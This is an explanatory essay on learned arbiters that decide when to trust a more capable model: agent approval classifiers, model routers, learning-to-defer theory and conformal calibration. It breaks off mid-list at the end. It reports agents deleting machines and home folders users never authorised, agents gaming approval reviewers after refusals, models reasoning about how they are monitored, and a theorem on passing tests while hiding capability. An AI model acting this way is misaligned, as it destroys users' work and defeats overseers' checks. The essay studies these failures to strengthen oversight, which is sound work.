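# Who checks the learned arbiter that decides when to trust a more capable model

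## What a learned arbiter is, and why it needs a check

A learned arbiter is a trained component of an AI system that decides, case by case, whether to let a more capable but less trusted model act or leave the decision to a safer fallback. Developers build arbiters into coding tools, services that choose between language models, and software that reads medical scans. This lets people use a strong model where it does well without relying on it everywhere. But the arbiter is also trained, so its reliability needs checking.

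Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on a computer, to remove the leftovers of an earlier build and compile the program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command that runs whatever clean-up steps are in the project's Makefile (a file of build instructions). A second model must allow or refuse the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two workspaces where the request and the command are word-for-word identical. The clean-up step deletes only the build folder in one workspace, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's recorded history.

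The second model here is the arbiter. The agent is the capable model, the stronger decider whose reliability or intentions nobody has established. The fallback is the safer decider that takes over when the arbiter withholds control from the agent. Here the fallback is the user, but elsewhere it may be a weaker model or a simple controller. Deferral means passing a case from the default decider to another.

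Other fields have their own names for the arbiter. A gate is a component that stops actions or lets them through. A router picks which of several language models will answer a question, and *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) treats it as a layer separate from those models. People who use routers usually worry more that the strong model is expensive than that it is untrustworthy, but the decision has the same structure. When a classifier can either label a scan itself or defer to a radiologist, the arbiter is called a deferral policy, or a "rejector" in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026). That paper traces the idea to 1957, when C. K. Chow studied classifiers that could decline to answer.

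### Two errors and what they cost

An arbiter can make two kinds of error. A wrong handover gives control to the capable model when the fallback would have done better. A needless withholding keeps control from the capable model when it would have done as well or better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the approval step in the company's coding agent, measures the same pair as a false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through) and a false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions that it blocks). Making a given arbiter stricter generally reduces wrong handovers and increases needless withholdings. An arbiter that refused everything would make no wrong handovers, but nobody would use it because the capable model would never get control.

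The two errors rarely do the same amount of harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they do if they are wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a scale for that damage, from 0 for a fully reversible local action to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The table lists three examples from that scale, each with the consequence of refusing the action needlessly.

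| Proposed action | Cost of a wrong handover (Anthropic's 0–10 scale) | Cost of a needless withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a scratch file in the local workspace | 0 | One retry |
| Delete rows from a production database | 7 | One retry, or a wait for the user |
| Leak a company's entire source code | 10 | One retry, or a wait for the user |

The last column hardly changes, because a refused agent usually finds another way to do the task. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the loss from wrongly allowing it and *W* the loss from needlessly refusing it (usually just a retry), and suppose that correct decisions cause no loss. Allowing the action then has an expected loss of *pH*, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W*, so the arbiter should allow it only when *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *H*). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half. If *H*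 is a thousand times *W*, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the arbiter should refuse even an action it rates 99% likely to be safe.

Needless refusals add up, though, and *W* can be larger than it looks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex who tire of approval requests switch to a mode in which the computer enforces no restrictions. A gate strict enough to annoy people may therefore leave them with no protection. The balance also shifts when the fallback is poor, because withholding control from a good model then hands the case to a bad decider.

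### Why people train the arbiter instead of writing rules

Anyone can read a written rule, and it gives the same result every time, but the boundary between safe and unsafe cases is hard to put into words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document published alongside a model, notes that instructions as simple as "clean the folder" can mask dangerous operations such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and its contents. A rule against `rm -rf` would block much ordinary tidying, while one that permits deletion whenever the user has asked for a clean-up would let through the destructive Makefile.

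Adding conditions to the rule is of limited help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. The user had authorised deleting three machines, so a rule would also have had to specify which machines the permission covered and what to do if they were missing. The next case would depend on some other detail. People also write bad rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that begins with the word `python`, which permits almost anything.

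Routers have the same difficulty. A designer can send long questions, or questions with rare words, to the stronger model, but length only roughly predicts whether a small model will get the answer wrong. Moslem and Kelleher contrast such hand-set thresholds, which need no training, with classifiers that learn from records of which model did well on which queries.

In coding tools, the arbiter is often a general-purpose language model working from a written policy. The rules are still explicit, and the learned part is applying them to cases their author did not foresee.

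Training cannot make up for information that the arbiter never receives. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool containing destructive code. The share of tasks that ended in harm was 71.6% with no approval step, 69.6% with a checker based mainly on static rules, and between 62.7% and 94.1% with three trained guard models that read only text. So the Makefile example is evidence against judging commands by their text, regardless of who or what judges them. The virtual-machine episode is a better argument for training, because the difficulty there is working out what a person meant.

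The software developer Simon Willison wrote in March 2026 that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protection against hostile instructions because it is non-deterministic, and that he would rather run agents in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and network connections by fixed rules. Trębacz and colleagues concede that AI-based protection is non-deterministic. Their own design keeps the sandbox and uses the arbiter only for actions that need to leave it. This seems the right division of labour, with fixed rules for what people can specify in advance and learned judgement for the rest, but the arbiter still rules on the actions that can reach other people's machines.

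### Distribution shift

People test an arbiter on one set of cases and then use it on others. Any difference between the two sets is distribution shift, and it can make the arbiter perform worse than it did in testing without anyone noticing.

*Parallax* (2026) describes a classifier that judged an agent's actions, such as file writes and outgoing emails, before they were carried out. The classifier had been trained for a different task, using examples of prompt injection, which is text planted in a file or web page to hijack an agent. In the strictest configuration, it wrongly blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions, each with a confidence of 1.00, so the score did not show that the classifier was working on unfamiliar material. The designers could see the fault only because they already knew that all 50 actions were legitimate.

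The fallback can change too. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. An arbiter that learned the radiologists' accuracy from early sessions would defer to them too readily by late morning, even if the scans and the classifier had not changed.

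Finally, the actions an arbiter must judge can change when developers replace the capable model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely, so an arbiter tested on the older model's actions would face a different mix after the upgrade. OpenAI also warns that its results, which come from use inside the company, do not directly measure safety outside it, where the mix of actions may also differ.

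### The regress

The need for a check on the arbiter follows from a short argument.

1. Nobody has established that the capable model is reliable in every case, so an arbiter decides when it may act.
2. The arbiter is a product of training, so how often it errs, and on which cases, is an empirical question too.
3. A developer can train another model to judge the arbiter's decisions. How often that model errs is then an empirical question of the same kind.
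4. Adding trained checkers therefore moves the question along and never, by itself, settles it.

The problem of checking the checker is older than language models. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) describes it in mathematics, where a proof deserves only as much trust as the person or program that checked it, and that checker also needs a check. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that an evaluator of AI systems cannot certify differences it cannot perceive. Finding what it misses takes a sharper evaluator, which has its own limits, so the regress, Mahran writes, "has no privileged end point".

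The argument shows that a stack of trained checkers can't provide certainty, but *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* itself accepts that repeated checking raises the probability of correctness. The gain depends on whether the checkers fail on the same cases. If an arbiter and its checker each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are unrelated, about 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If they share all their blind spots, 10% get past both, and the second model catches nothing the first missed. Step 3 is therefore the step to challenge, because a developer may be able to check the arbiter with something other than another trained model.

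Three candidates for checking the arbiter come up repeatedly. The first is ground truth, the correct answer or outcome established independently of the arbiter and the models it chooses between, such as a biopsy result or a count of surviving files. The second is proof, either that the arbiter's errors stay within a limit or that a switch simple enough for engineers to verify behaves correctly. The third is an independent check by a person or an instrument whose mistakes have different causes from the arbiter's.

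### Errors that ignore the arbiter, and behaviour that adapts to it

How far we can trust a test of the arbiter depends on why the capable model goes wrong. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent reportedly deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an AI investor, during a clean-up task on 10 July 2026. OpenAI looked into a handful of similar reports. In a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, reproduced in Willison (2026), it said that the model tries to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that points to the user's own folder, as a temporary directory, and then deletes the real folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI describes such deletions as extremely rare. They happened mostly with no sandbox and no automatic reviewer switched on, so the mistake did not result from a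 reviewer's weaknesses.

Switching the arbiter on does not change which errors of this kind the model makes, so ordinary sampling can estimate how often the arbiter misses them. Suppose an arbiter lets through 5 of 100 dangerous commands drawn from real use. If future commands come from the same source, its long-run miss rate is probably between 2% and 11%, and a larger sample would narrow the range. The estimate can still be wrong if the distribution of commands shifts.

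Suppose the capable model, or someone steering it, can find out which 5 commands got through. If one of them works every time, the model can keep using it, and the miss rate on the attempts that matter approaches 100%. The 5% average was correct for the original sample, but that sample no longer represents the commands the model sends. An adaptive opponent needs only one usable gap, and a random sample may easily contain no example of it.

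An agent can adapt to the arbiter without having hidden aims. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: excess zeal, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. The first two are mostly independent of the arbiter. But a refused agent typically receives the reason for the refusal and tries again, and Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. They watch for attempts to game the reviewer and stop the session after repeated denials. Prompt injection can also be adapted to the arbiter if the attacker has studied it.

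Mahran proves a theorem for the adaptive case about a model that can distinguish every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and perhaps more. If the model also knows how the evaluator perceives inputs, then for any test the evaluator can grade, there is a way of answering that passes and hides the model's extra discernment. The theorem shows that such behaviour exists, but not whether a given model could work it out or would be disposed to.

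The evidence on actual models is thinner. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored more often than its predecessor did on a set of alignment tests, but hardly ever in simulations of ordinary use. Evasion of this sort would probably begin with such reasoning, though the reasoning alone falls short of evasion. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer should not count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intent, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. Neither benchmark that Wu and colleagues used includes an attacker who adapts to the arbiter. Anthropic did commission synthetic attacks designed to find its classifier's gaps, and it cautions against reading the resulting miss rate as the rate on real traffic. Likewise, a low miss rate on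 real traffic gives little idea of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

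## Learning to defer: what the training guarantee proves

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which developers train a classifier together with an arbiter that passes some cases to an expert. For example, the classifier might label chest X-rays, with the radiologist on duty as the expert. Here the classifier is the capable model and the expert is the fallback, but the mathematics is the same whichever is stronger. The expert can also be another model.

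Researchers have proved that if training succeeds in a precise sense, the arbiter makes the best possible choice between classifier and expert. Checking a proof doesn't require another trained model, so these results could offer a way out of the regress, depending on what the theorems assume.

### The deferral loss and the best possible rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote down the quantity that such a system should minimise. Let *x* be the input, *y* the correct label, *h*(*x*) the classifier's label and *m* the expert's answer. The arbiter's decision *r*(*x*) is 0 when the classifier decides and 1 when the case goes to the expert. The deferral loss is

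*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + (1{*m* ≠ *y*} + *c*) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, *c* is the penalty for asking the expert, and E is the average over all cases. Each wrong final answer adds 1 to the loss, whoever gave it, and each consultation adds *c*. Setting *c* to 0.05 means the designer would accept one extra error to avoid twenty consultations.

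The arbiter's choice on one input has no effect on any other, so the best rule follows from looking at a single input.

1. If the classifier keeps the case, its best answer is the likeliest label. Let *p* be the probability that this label is correct. The expected loss is 1 − *p*.
2. If the case goes to the expert, who is right on inputs like this one with probability *e*, the expected loss is 1 − *e* + *c*.
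3. Deferring is therefore better when *e* − *c* is greater than *p*.

Suppose the classifier's most likely label is correct with probability 0.70, the expert is right with probability 0.80, and asking the expert adds 0.05 to the loss. The expected loss is 0.30 if the arbiter keeps the case and 0.25 if it defers, so it should defer. If asking added more than 0.10, it should keep the case.

Both probabilities refer to this particular input. An expert who is right 95% of the time overall may still be the worse choice on one sort of scan. The expert can also beat the best possible image classifier, because a radiologist may know things about the patient that the image doesn't show.

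The probability *p* is how often the label is correct, which may differ from the confidence score the classifier reports. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a classifier that is already fixed, which is to defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least *c*. If an overconfident classifier reports 0.95 on inputs where it is right 70% of the time, an arbiter that relied on the score would keep a case it should defer.

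### Why training needs a substitute loss

Developers usually train a neural network by making many small changes to its parameters, each in the direction that reduces the loss. The deferral loss doesn't provide that direction because it counts errors. A tiny change in the parameters usually changes no answers, so the count stays flat and then jumps.

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a better search algorithm doesn't solve this in general, even in one of the simplest cases. The paper considers a classifier and an arbiter that each split the inputs with a flat boundary, and assumes that some such pair makes no errors. Without deferral, linear programming quickly finds a perfect flat boundary if one exists. With deferral, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair whose error is even slightly below one half, unless NP = RP, which would give fast randomised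 algorithms for problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

The proof starts from a known hard problem, finding two flat boundaries such that a point is positive only if it lies on the right side of both. If the expert always answers "negative", the classifier can supply one boundary and the arbiter the other, so anyone who could train the pair quickly could also solve the hard problem quickly. Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method based on integer programming, but it works only for moderately sized problems.

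Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that stands in for the error count. This substitution is justified if the surrogate is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a rich enough model, minimising it also minimises the true loss.

### The 2020 surrogate loss

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label. A network for ten kinds of image gets an eleventh output, and a softmax function turns the eleven scores into positive shares *q* that add up to 1. The loss on one training example is

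−log *q*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *q*(defer)

The first term is the ordinary training loss for classifiers, and it shrinks as the correct label's share approaches 1. The second term is present only if the expert got this example right, and it shrinks as the share for "defer" grows. If the expert got it wrong, only the first term remains, so training raises the correct label's share and lowers the share for "defer". In use, the system chooses the output with the largest share, and if that is "defer", the expert decides.

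Minimising this loss recovers the best rule for the following reason.

1. Take the average over many examples with the same input. Label *k* is correct with probability η(*k*), and the expert is right with probability *e*. The average loss is −Σ η(*k*) log *q*(*k*) − *e* log *q*(defer).
2. The probabilities η(*k*) add up to 1, so the weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + *e*.
3. A sum of this form is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight. That gives *q*(*k*) = η(*k*)/(1 + *e*) and *q*(defer) = *e*/(1 + *e*).
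4. The denominators are equal, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when *e* exceeds the largest η(*k*), which is *p*. This is the best rule with no cost of asking.

In the example, the most likely label gets 0.70/1.80, or about 0.39, and "defer" gets 0.80/1.80, or about 0.44. A more general form of the loss accounts for the cost of asking by weighting each output by the highest cost of any output on that example minus its own cost. With an asking cost of 0.05, the average weights are 0.76 for deferring and 0.71 for the most likely label, the same 0.05 gap as in the original rule.

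A loss without this property can fail badly. Mozannar and Sontag also tested an older loss that treats the classifier and the expert as a mixture of two predictors. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a simulated expert that was perfect on some classes and guessed on the others. With the older loss, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so keeping every case looked best. The system therefore wrongly kept the cases in which the expert would have done better.

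Consistency does not, however, establish how much training data is enough. Another approach trains one model to estimate the classifier's chance of being right and another to estimate the expert's, and defers when the expert's is higher. This method is also consistent, but with 2,000 training images it reached 62.33% accuracy, compared with 70.12% for the 2020 loss.

### Stronger forms of consistency

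The 2020 theorem establishes Bayes-consistency, which means that if the surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the deferral loss approaches its own. Both minimums are taken over all functions, but a real network can compute only some of them. Among those, the function that minimizes the surrogate loss may perform poorly on the deferral loss.

Mozannar and Sontag saw this in a test on artificial data, where they allowed only flat boundaries. Their consistent loss matched the method of comparing two confidence estimates. A variant of the loss that ignores the correct label wherever the expert is right beat that method by 6.39 percentage points on average, because the classifier no longer used its limited capacity on cases the expert could handle.

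Realizable *H*-consistency addresses this weakness. Let *H* be the set of functions that the developer is willing to search. If some member of *H* makes no errors, then minimising the surrogate within *H* must also find a member that makes none. Mozannar and colleagues showed that the 2020 loss fails this test, and proposed a replacement that passes it:

−2 log( *q*(*y*) + 1{*m* = *y*} · *q*(defer) )

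When the expert is right, the correct label and "defer" are equally acceptable, so the network doesn't have to learn to label cases it will defer. The proof covers any *H* in which multiplying all the scores by a constant gives another member of *H*, as with linear functions and many neural networks.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) settled an open question in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* by proving that the new loss is also Bayes-consistent. The two properties cover different situations. Realizable consistency applies only in the rather narrow case where some system in *H* makes no errors. The example falls outside that case, because even the best choice has an expected loss of 0.25.

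Both properties also describe only the end point of training. An *H*-consistency bound says something about a model that has not quite got there. Leaving out a correction, it has the form

excess deferral loss ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss)

where "excess" means the distance from the best member of *H*, and Γ is a known function that never decreases and has Γ(0) = 0. If Γ were the square root, a surrogate loss within 0.0001 of its best value would guarantee a deferral loss within 0.01 of its best.

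The correction, called the minimizability gap, appears on both sides of the bound. It measures how much better *H* could do if a different member could be chosen for each input. The gap is zero when *H* contains every function, so a bound of this kind implies Bayes-consistency. It doesn't imply realizable consistency, because the gap can be positive even when a perfect system exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong found a loss with all three properties, for any cost of deferring, by replacing the logarithm with one minus the share.

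### Several experts

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended these results to systems that choose among several experts. Their analysis covers both joint training and the two-stage case, in which the predictor already exists and developers train only the arbiter. The two-stage case is more useful for large models, which are too expensive to retrain just to add an arbiter. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* describes the work as the most general consistency analysis of learning to defer known to its authors. However, the proof of realizable consistency for joint training no longer covers the logarithmic loss when there is more than one expert, and the two-stage results need extra assumptions when there are more than two.

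*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens before training reaches the minimum of the loss. The best rule for several experts compares *p* with the highest *e* among them. The natural extension of the 2020 loss adds a term for every expert who is right, so the denominator becomes 1 plus the sum of every expert's *e*. If the expert in the example had seven identical colleagues, the most likely label's share would fall from 0.39 to about 0.095 and each expert's from 0.44 to about 0.108. The order would still be correct, but the gap would be about a quarter as large, so a smaller estimation error could reverse it.

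Training also gives disproportionate weight to examples that many experts get right. If six of eight experts get an example right, it carries seven times the weight it would in ordinary training. Such examples tend to be easy, so the network concentrates on cases where the choice hardly matters. An earlier fix rewards only the correct expert with the highest score, but this lowers the scores of the other correct experts and can suppress a specialist who rarely has the highest score.

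Montreuil and colleagues propose a decoupled surrogate instead. One softmax handles the labels, and each expert gets a separate output between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the expert is right. When the surrogate loss is minimized, these outputs equal the true probabilities. The bound on the excess deferral loss contains the constant max{2√2, √(2*J*/λ)}, where *J* is the number of experts and λ/*J* is the weight given to each in training. If that weight stays fixed, the constant does not grow with the number of experts. In experiments with three real datasets, it was the only method compared that both stayed stable as the pool of experts grew and beat a classifier working alone on all three.

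The decoupled version is also easier to check. With the shared softmax, an auditor has to calculate *e*, the probability that the expert is right, as *q*(defer)/(1 − *q*(defer)). If the network gives "defer" a share of 0.6, the result is 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. A separate output of 0.80 is a valid probability, and an auditor can compare it with the expert's record on similar cases.

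### What the theorems leave open

All of these results concern average error, which can hide large differences between groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested the detection of offensive tweets with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The rate of wrongly flagged tweets was higher for African-American English by 0.226 with the classifier alone and by 0.03 with the expert. When an arbiter chose between them by comparing confidence estimates, the gap rose to 0.449, and an arbiter trained with their own loss did not do significantly better. The combined system was less fair than either the classifier or the expert alone, which does not contradict the theorems.

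The average also counts every error equally by default. General versions of the loss let the designer set different penalties for different mistakes, but the proof holds even if those penalties are badly chosen.

For problems with two labels, Mozannar and Sontag bound how far a system fitted to *n* examples can fall short of the best in its class. One term of the bound is about 0.027 for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, and other terms grow with the richness of the classifier and the arbiter. The bound applies to the classifier and arbiter that together make the fewest errors on the training examples, a pair that no fast algorithm can be relied on to find. The surrogate only partly avoids this problem. It is convex in the scores, so it has no false minima there, but it isn't convex in the parameters of a neural network, so training may stop short of the minimum that the theorems describe.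 Conformal calibration, which uses held-out cases to set a threshold after training, does not depend on reaching that minimum.

### When the expert gets worse

The theorems also assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and that the expert keeps behaving as it did in those examples. Suppose the expert in the example gets tired and is now right with probability 0.60, while the arbiter still uses 0.80. The arbiter follows the rule that was optimal for its training data, so it compares 0.75 with 0.70 and defers as before. The true expected loss of deferring is now 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the classifier. Every such deferral is a needless withholding that can't be detected from the input.

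A short calculation limits how much damage a shift can do. Let *P* be the old distribution of complete cases (input, correct label and expert's answer) and *Q* the new one. Let ℓ(*z*), between 0 and 1, be the loss of a fixed system on case *z*. The total variation distance TV(*P*, *Q*) is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one event. The change in average loss is

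Σ ℓ(*z*) · (*Q*(*z*) − *P*(*z*)) ≤ Σ (*Q*(*z*) − *P*(*z*)) over the cases where *Q*(*z*) > *P*(*z*) = TV(*P*, *Q*)

The inequality holds because neither dropping the negative terms nor replacing ℓ(*z*) by 1 can lower the sum. The average loss can therefore rise by at most the total variation distance. In the example, the expert's chance of being right falls by 0.20, and the distance is 0.20. The cost of asking doesn't change, so the expected loss also rises by 0.20, from 0.25 to 0.45. If such cases make up a tenth of the total and nothing else changes, the distance and the rise in expected loss are both 0.02.

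The bound is useful only to the extent that the distance is known, and the distance is hard to measure. If a hospital buys a scanner that adds a faint pattern to every image, no new image exactly matches an old one. The distance is then close to 1 and the bound allows any loss, even if the pattern doesn't affect anyone's accuracy. If fatigue makes a radiologist less accurate, the images don't change, and only correct labels can reveal the shift.

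In the extreme case, an opponent sends only the 5% of dangerous commands that the arbiter lets through. The new distribution is the old one restricted to that 5%, so the distance between them is 0.95, and the miss rate again rises by the full amount the bound allows.

If the expert's decline follows a pattern, the arbiter can learn it. Mou and colleagues, who collected the evidence on tired radiologists, replaced *e* with a probability that depends on the time as well as the input, and proved that the best rule changes accordingly. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. Arbiters that accounted for time scored between 0.9 and 3.5 percentage points higher than a standard one. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, though one annotator's was too small to distinguish from chance.

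Most of the improvement came from the pattern learned in training. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. That feedback matters more when the expert departs from the pattern, but the arbiter receives it only for cases it defers. As Mou and colleagues point out, a system that rarely defers cannot detect that the expert has recovered. An arbiter that overrates the expert keeps deferring and can detect the expert's mistakes, whereas one that underrates the expert stops deferring, so its wrong decisions can continue indefinitely.

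### Arbiters that keep learning

Research on online learning to defer responds to these problems by letting the arbiter keep learning while it is in use. The arbiter decides one case at a time and updates on the feedback it receives. The guarantee concerns regret, which is the arbiter's total loss over *T* cases minus the total loss of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average excess loss per case shrinks towards zero.

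*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for experts whose availability and accuracy change over time. The bound grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of cases, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of labels and experts. Without that factor, the bound averages about 0.1 per case over a thousand cases and 0.01 over a million.

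The growth rate improves to √*T* if one option holds nearly all of the score on every case. For a million cases, "nearly all" means 99.9%, whereas the leading option in the running example holds 44%. Dang and colleagues don't claim that their own experiments meet this condition.

The main theorem also requires linear scores and a zero minimizability gap. The sequence of cases may be arbitrary but must be fixed in advance, so the theorem does not cover an agent that experiments on the arbiter and repeats whatever works. The best fixed rule can also be a low standard. Suppose the expert's accuracy alternates between 0.95 and 0.45, and nothing in the input shows which applies. The best fixed rule is never to defer, with an average loss of 0.30, while a rule that could follow the changes would achieve 0.20. An arbiter could therefore have no regret and still fall well short of what was possible.

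These bounds depend on feedback. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) distinguishes full information, where the system learns the loss every available choice would have incurred, from bandit feedback, where it learns only the loss from the choice it made. Dang and colleagues need only bandit feedback, but they need it on every case, so someone must determine each time whether the chosen decider was right. Their method must also sometimes pick at random among all available labels and experts, which in a hospital would mean giving some patients a random diagnosis. The rate of random picks falls to 10% by the thousandth case and 1% by the millionth.

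Often the arbiter doesn't get even bandit feedback, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that gives each answer with one of *K* levels of confidence and can defer to a queue of human experts. The arbiter learns the correct answer only if it defers, and only once an expert has worked through the queue. If a few lucky answers make it too optimistic about one level, it accepts every answer at that level and never gets the evidence that would correct it. As with an underrated expert, only the mistake that gives control to the capable model persists.

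Saketos and colleagues use a pessimistic arbiter, which assumes that the model's accuracy at each level is the lowest value compatible with the evidence. It therefore defers until the evidence shows that the model is accurate enough. With 50,000 queries planned, it assumes an accuracy of only about 0.77 after 50 reviewed answers, all correct, and about 0.97 after 500. Regret then grows at worst roughly as √(*KT*), and only in proportion to *K* log *T* if the model's accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the point at which deferring becomes the better choice. They also prove that no method can do much better.

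These results assume that the model's accuracy at each level stays constant and that the experts are always right. The second assumption excludes the tired expert. If the expert's answer counts as the truth, an expert whose accuracy has fallen from 0.80 to 0.60 still looks perfect, and the arbiter learns the expert's mistakes as correct answers. The labels must therefore come from another source. Mozannar and colleagues suggest a consensus of three or more radiologists that excludes the one acting as the expert.

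Forecasting is the favourable case because the outcome becomes known whatever the arbiter chooses. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, even against an ideal arbiter that may change its choice every round. Their method uses no random experiments. The system sees the true value every round and the forecast of any expert it consults, and it starts with an archive of past forecasts from all the experts. It also needs an accurate statistical model of how the experts and the outcome move together, so justifying trust in the arbiter depends partly on showing that this model is accurate.

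Even with perfect feedback, a regret bound limits only the total regret across all actions. This suits forecasting, where errors are frequent and individually small, much better than it suits a coding agent. If deleting a production database counts as a loss of 1, a total regret of around 10,000 over a million actions could include thousands of deleted databases.

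## Conformal calibration: a limit on errors set from held-out cases

Conformal calibration sets a limit on a trained arbiter's errors. The developer holds back a set of labelled cases, runs the arbiter on them, and counts how often it is wrong at each possible threshold. The method doesn't depend on how the arbiter works, so it can be used on a network that nobody understands.

### Choosing the threshold

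Suppose the arbiter scores each case by how safe it seems to let the capable model act, and hands over control when the score is above a threshold λ. For each held-out case, the developer finds out what the capable model and the fallback would each have done. The loss is 1 if the arbiter makes a wrong handover at that threshold and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can only remove wrong handovers, so the total loss is monotone, meaning it never increases as λ rises.

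Conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold, and therefore the most permissive arbiter, that satisfies

(total loss + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of held-out cases and α is the limit. With *n* = 999 and α = 0.05, the total loss plus 1 can be at most 50, so the condition allows 49 wrong handovers. The developer lowers the threshold until any further step would produce a fiftieth. The probability of a wrong handover on the next case is then at most 5%.

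The proof rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the held-out cases and the new case could be shuffled together without changing their joint probability.

1. Imagine adding the new case, with its true loss, to the 999 others and choosing the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 is at most 5%.
2. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most 5%.
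3. The developer can't see the new case's loss and assumes the worst value, 1, which is the "+ 1" in the condition. The resulting threshold is at least as high as the imagined one.
4. Raising the threshold never increases the loss, so the limit also holds at the developer's threshold.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states two further conditions. First, the trained model must stay fixed, and exchangeability must hold given its training data. Second, the most cautious setting must always meet the target, which it does here because an arbiter that never hands over control makes no wrong handovers.

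Step 4 fails if the loss counts every wrong final answer, whoever gave it, because a stricter arbiter might take a case the model would get right and give it to a radiologist who gets it wrong. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a limit for such losses that is useful when the held-out set is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies instead on stability, which roughly means that adding one case hardly changes the calibration result.

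The limit holds for any score, even a useless one, but a poor score makes the system less useful because the arbiter can hand over fewer cases. Suppose the capable model would do worse than the fallback on 20% of cases, and wrong handovers are limited to 5% of all cases. An arbiter with random scores could hand over only about a quarter of all cases, while one that ranked the cases perfectly could hand over 85%.

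*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses the method to decide when a language model may answer and when a more cautious "Guardian" takes over. The arbiter is a threshold on the gap between the model's scores for its top two answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the small GPT-4.1 nano answered first and the stronger GPT-4.1 was the Guardian. With 400 held-out questions and a limit of 0.10, expected accuracy could fall at most ten points below the Guardian's 83.3%. Accuracy averaged 76.6%, with the Guardian handling 62.1% of the questions. That was 3.1 points better than random routing at the same cost, though at the loosest limit, 0.25, random routing did slightly better. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone, limiting the rate of harmful actions among those they carry out.

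### Weaker overseers and a baseline action

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, studied agents that take many actions in a row. They replaced the held-out set with feedback during use, so they did not need to assume exchangeability. Their arbiter combines the scores of several overseers, typically models weaker than the agent, and compares each proposed action with a baseline action that the designer considers harmless, such as doing nothing.

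1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility *U*, its own estimate of how good the action is.
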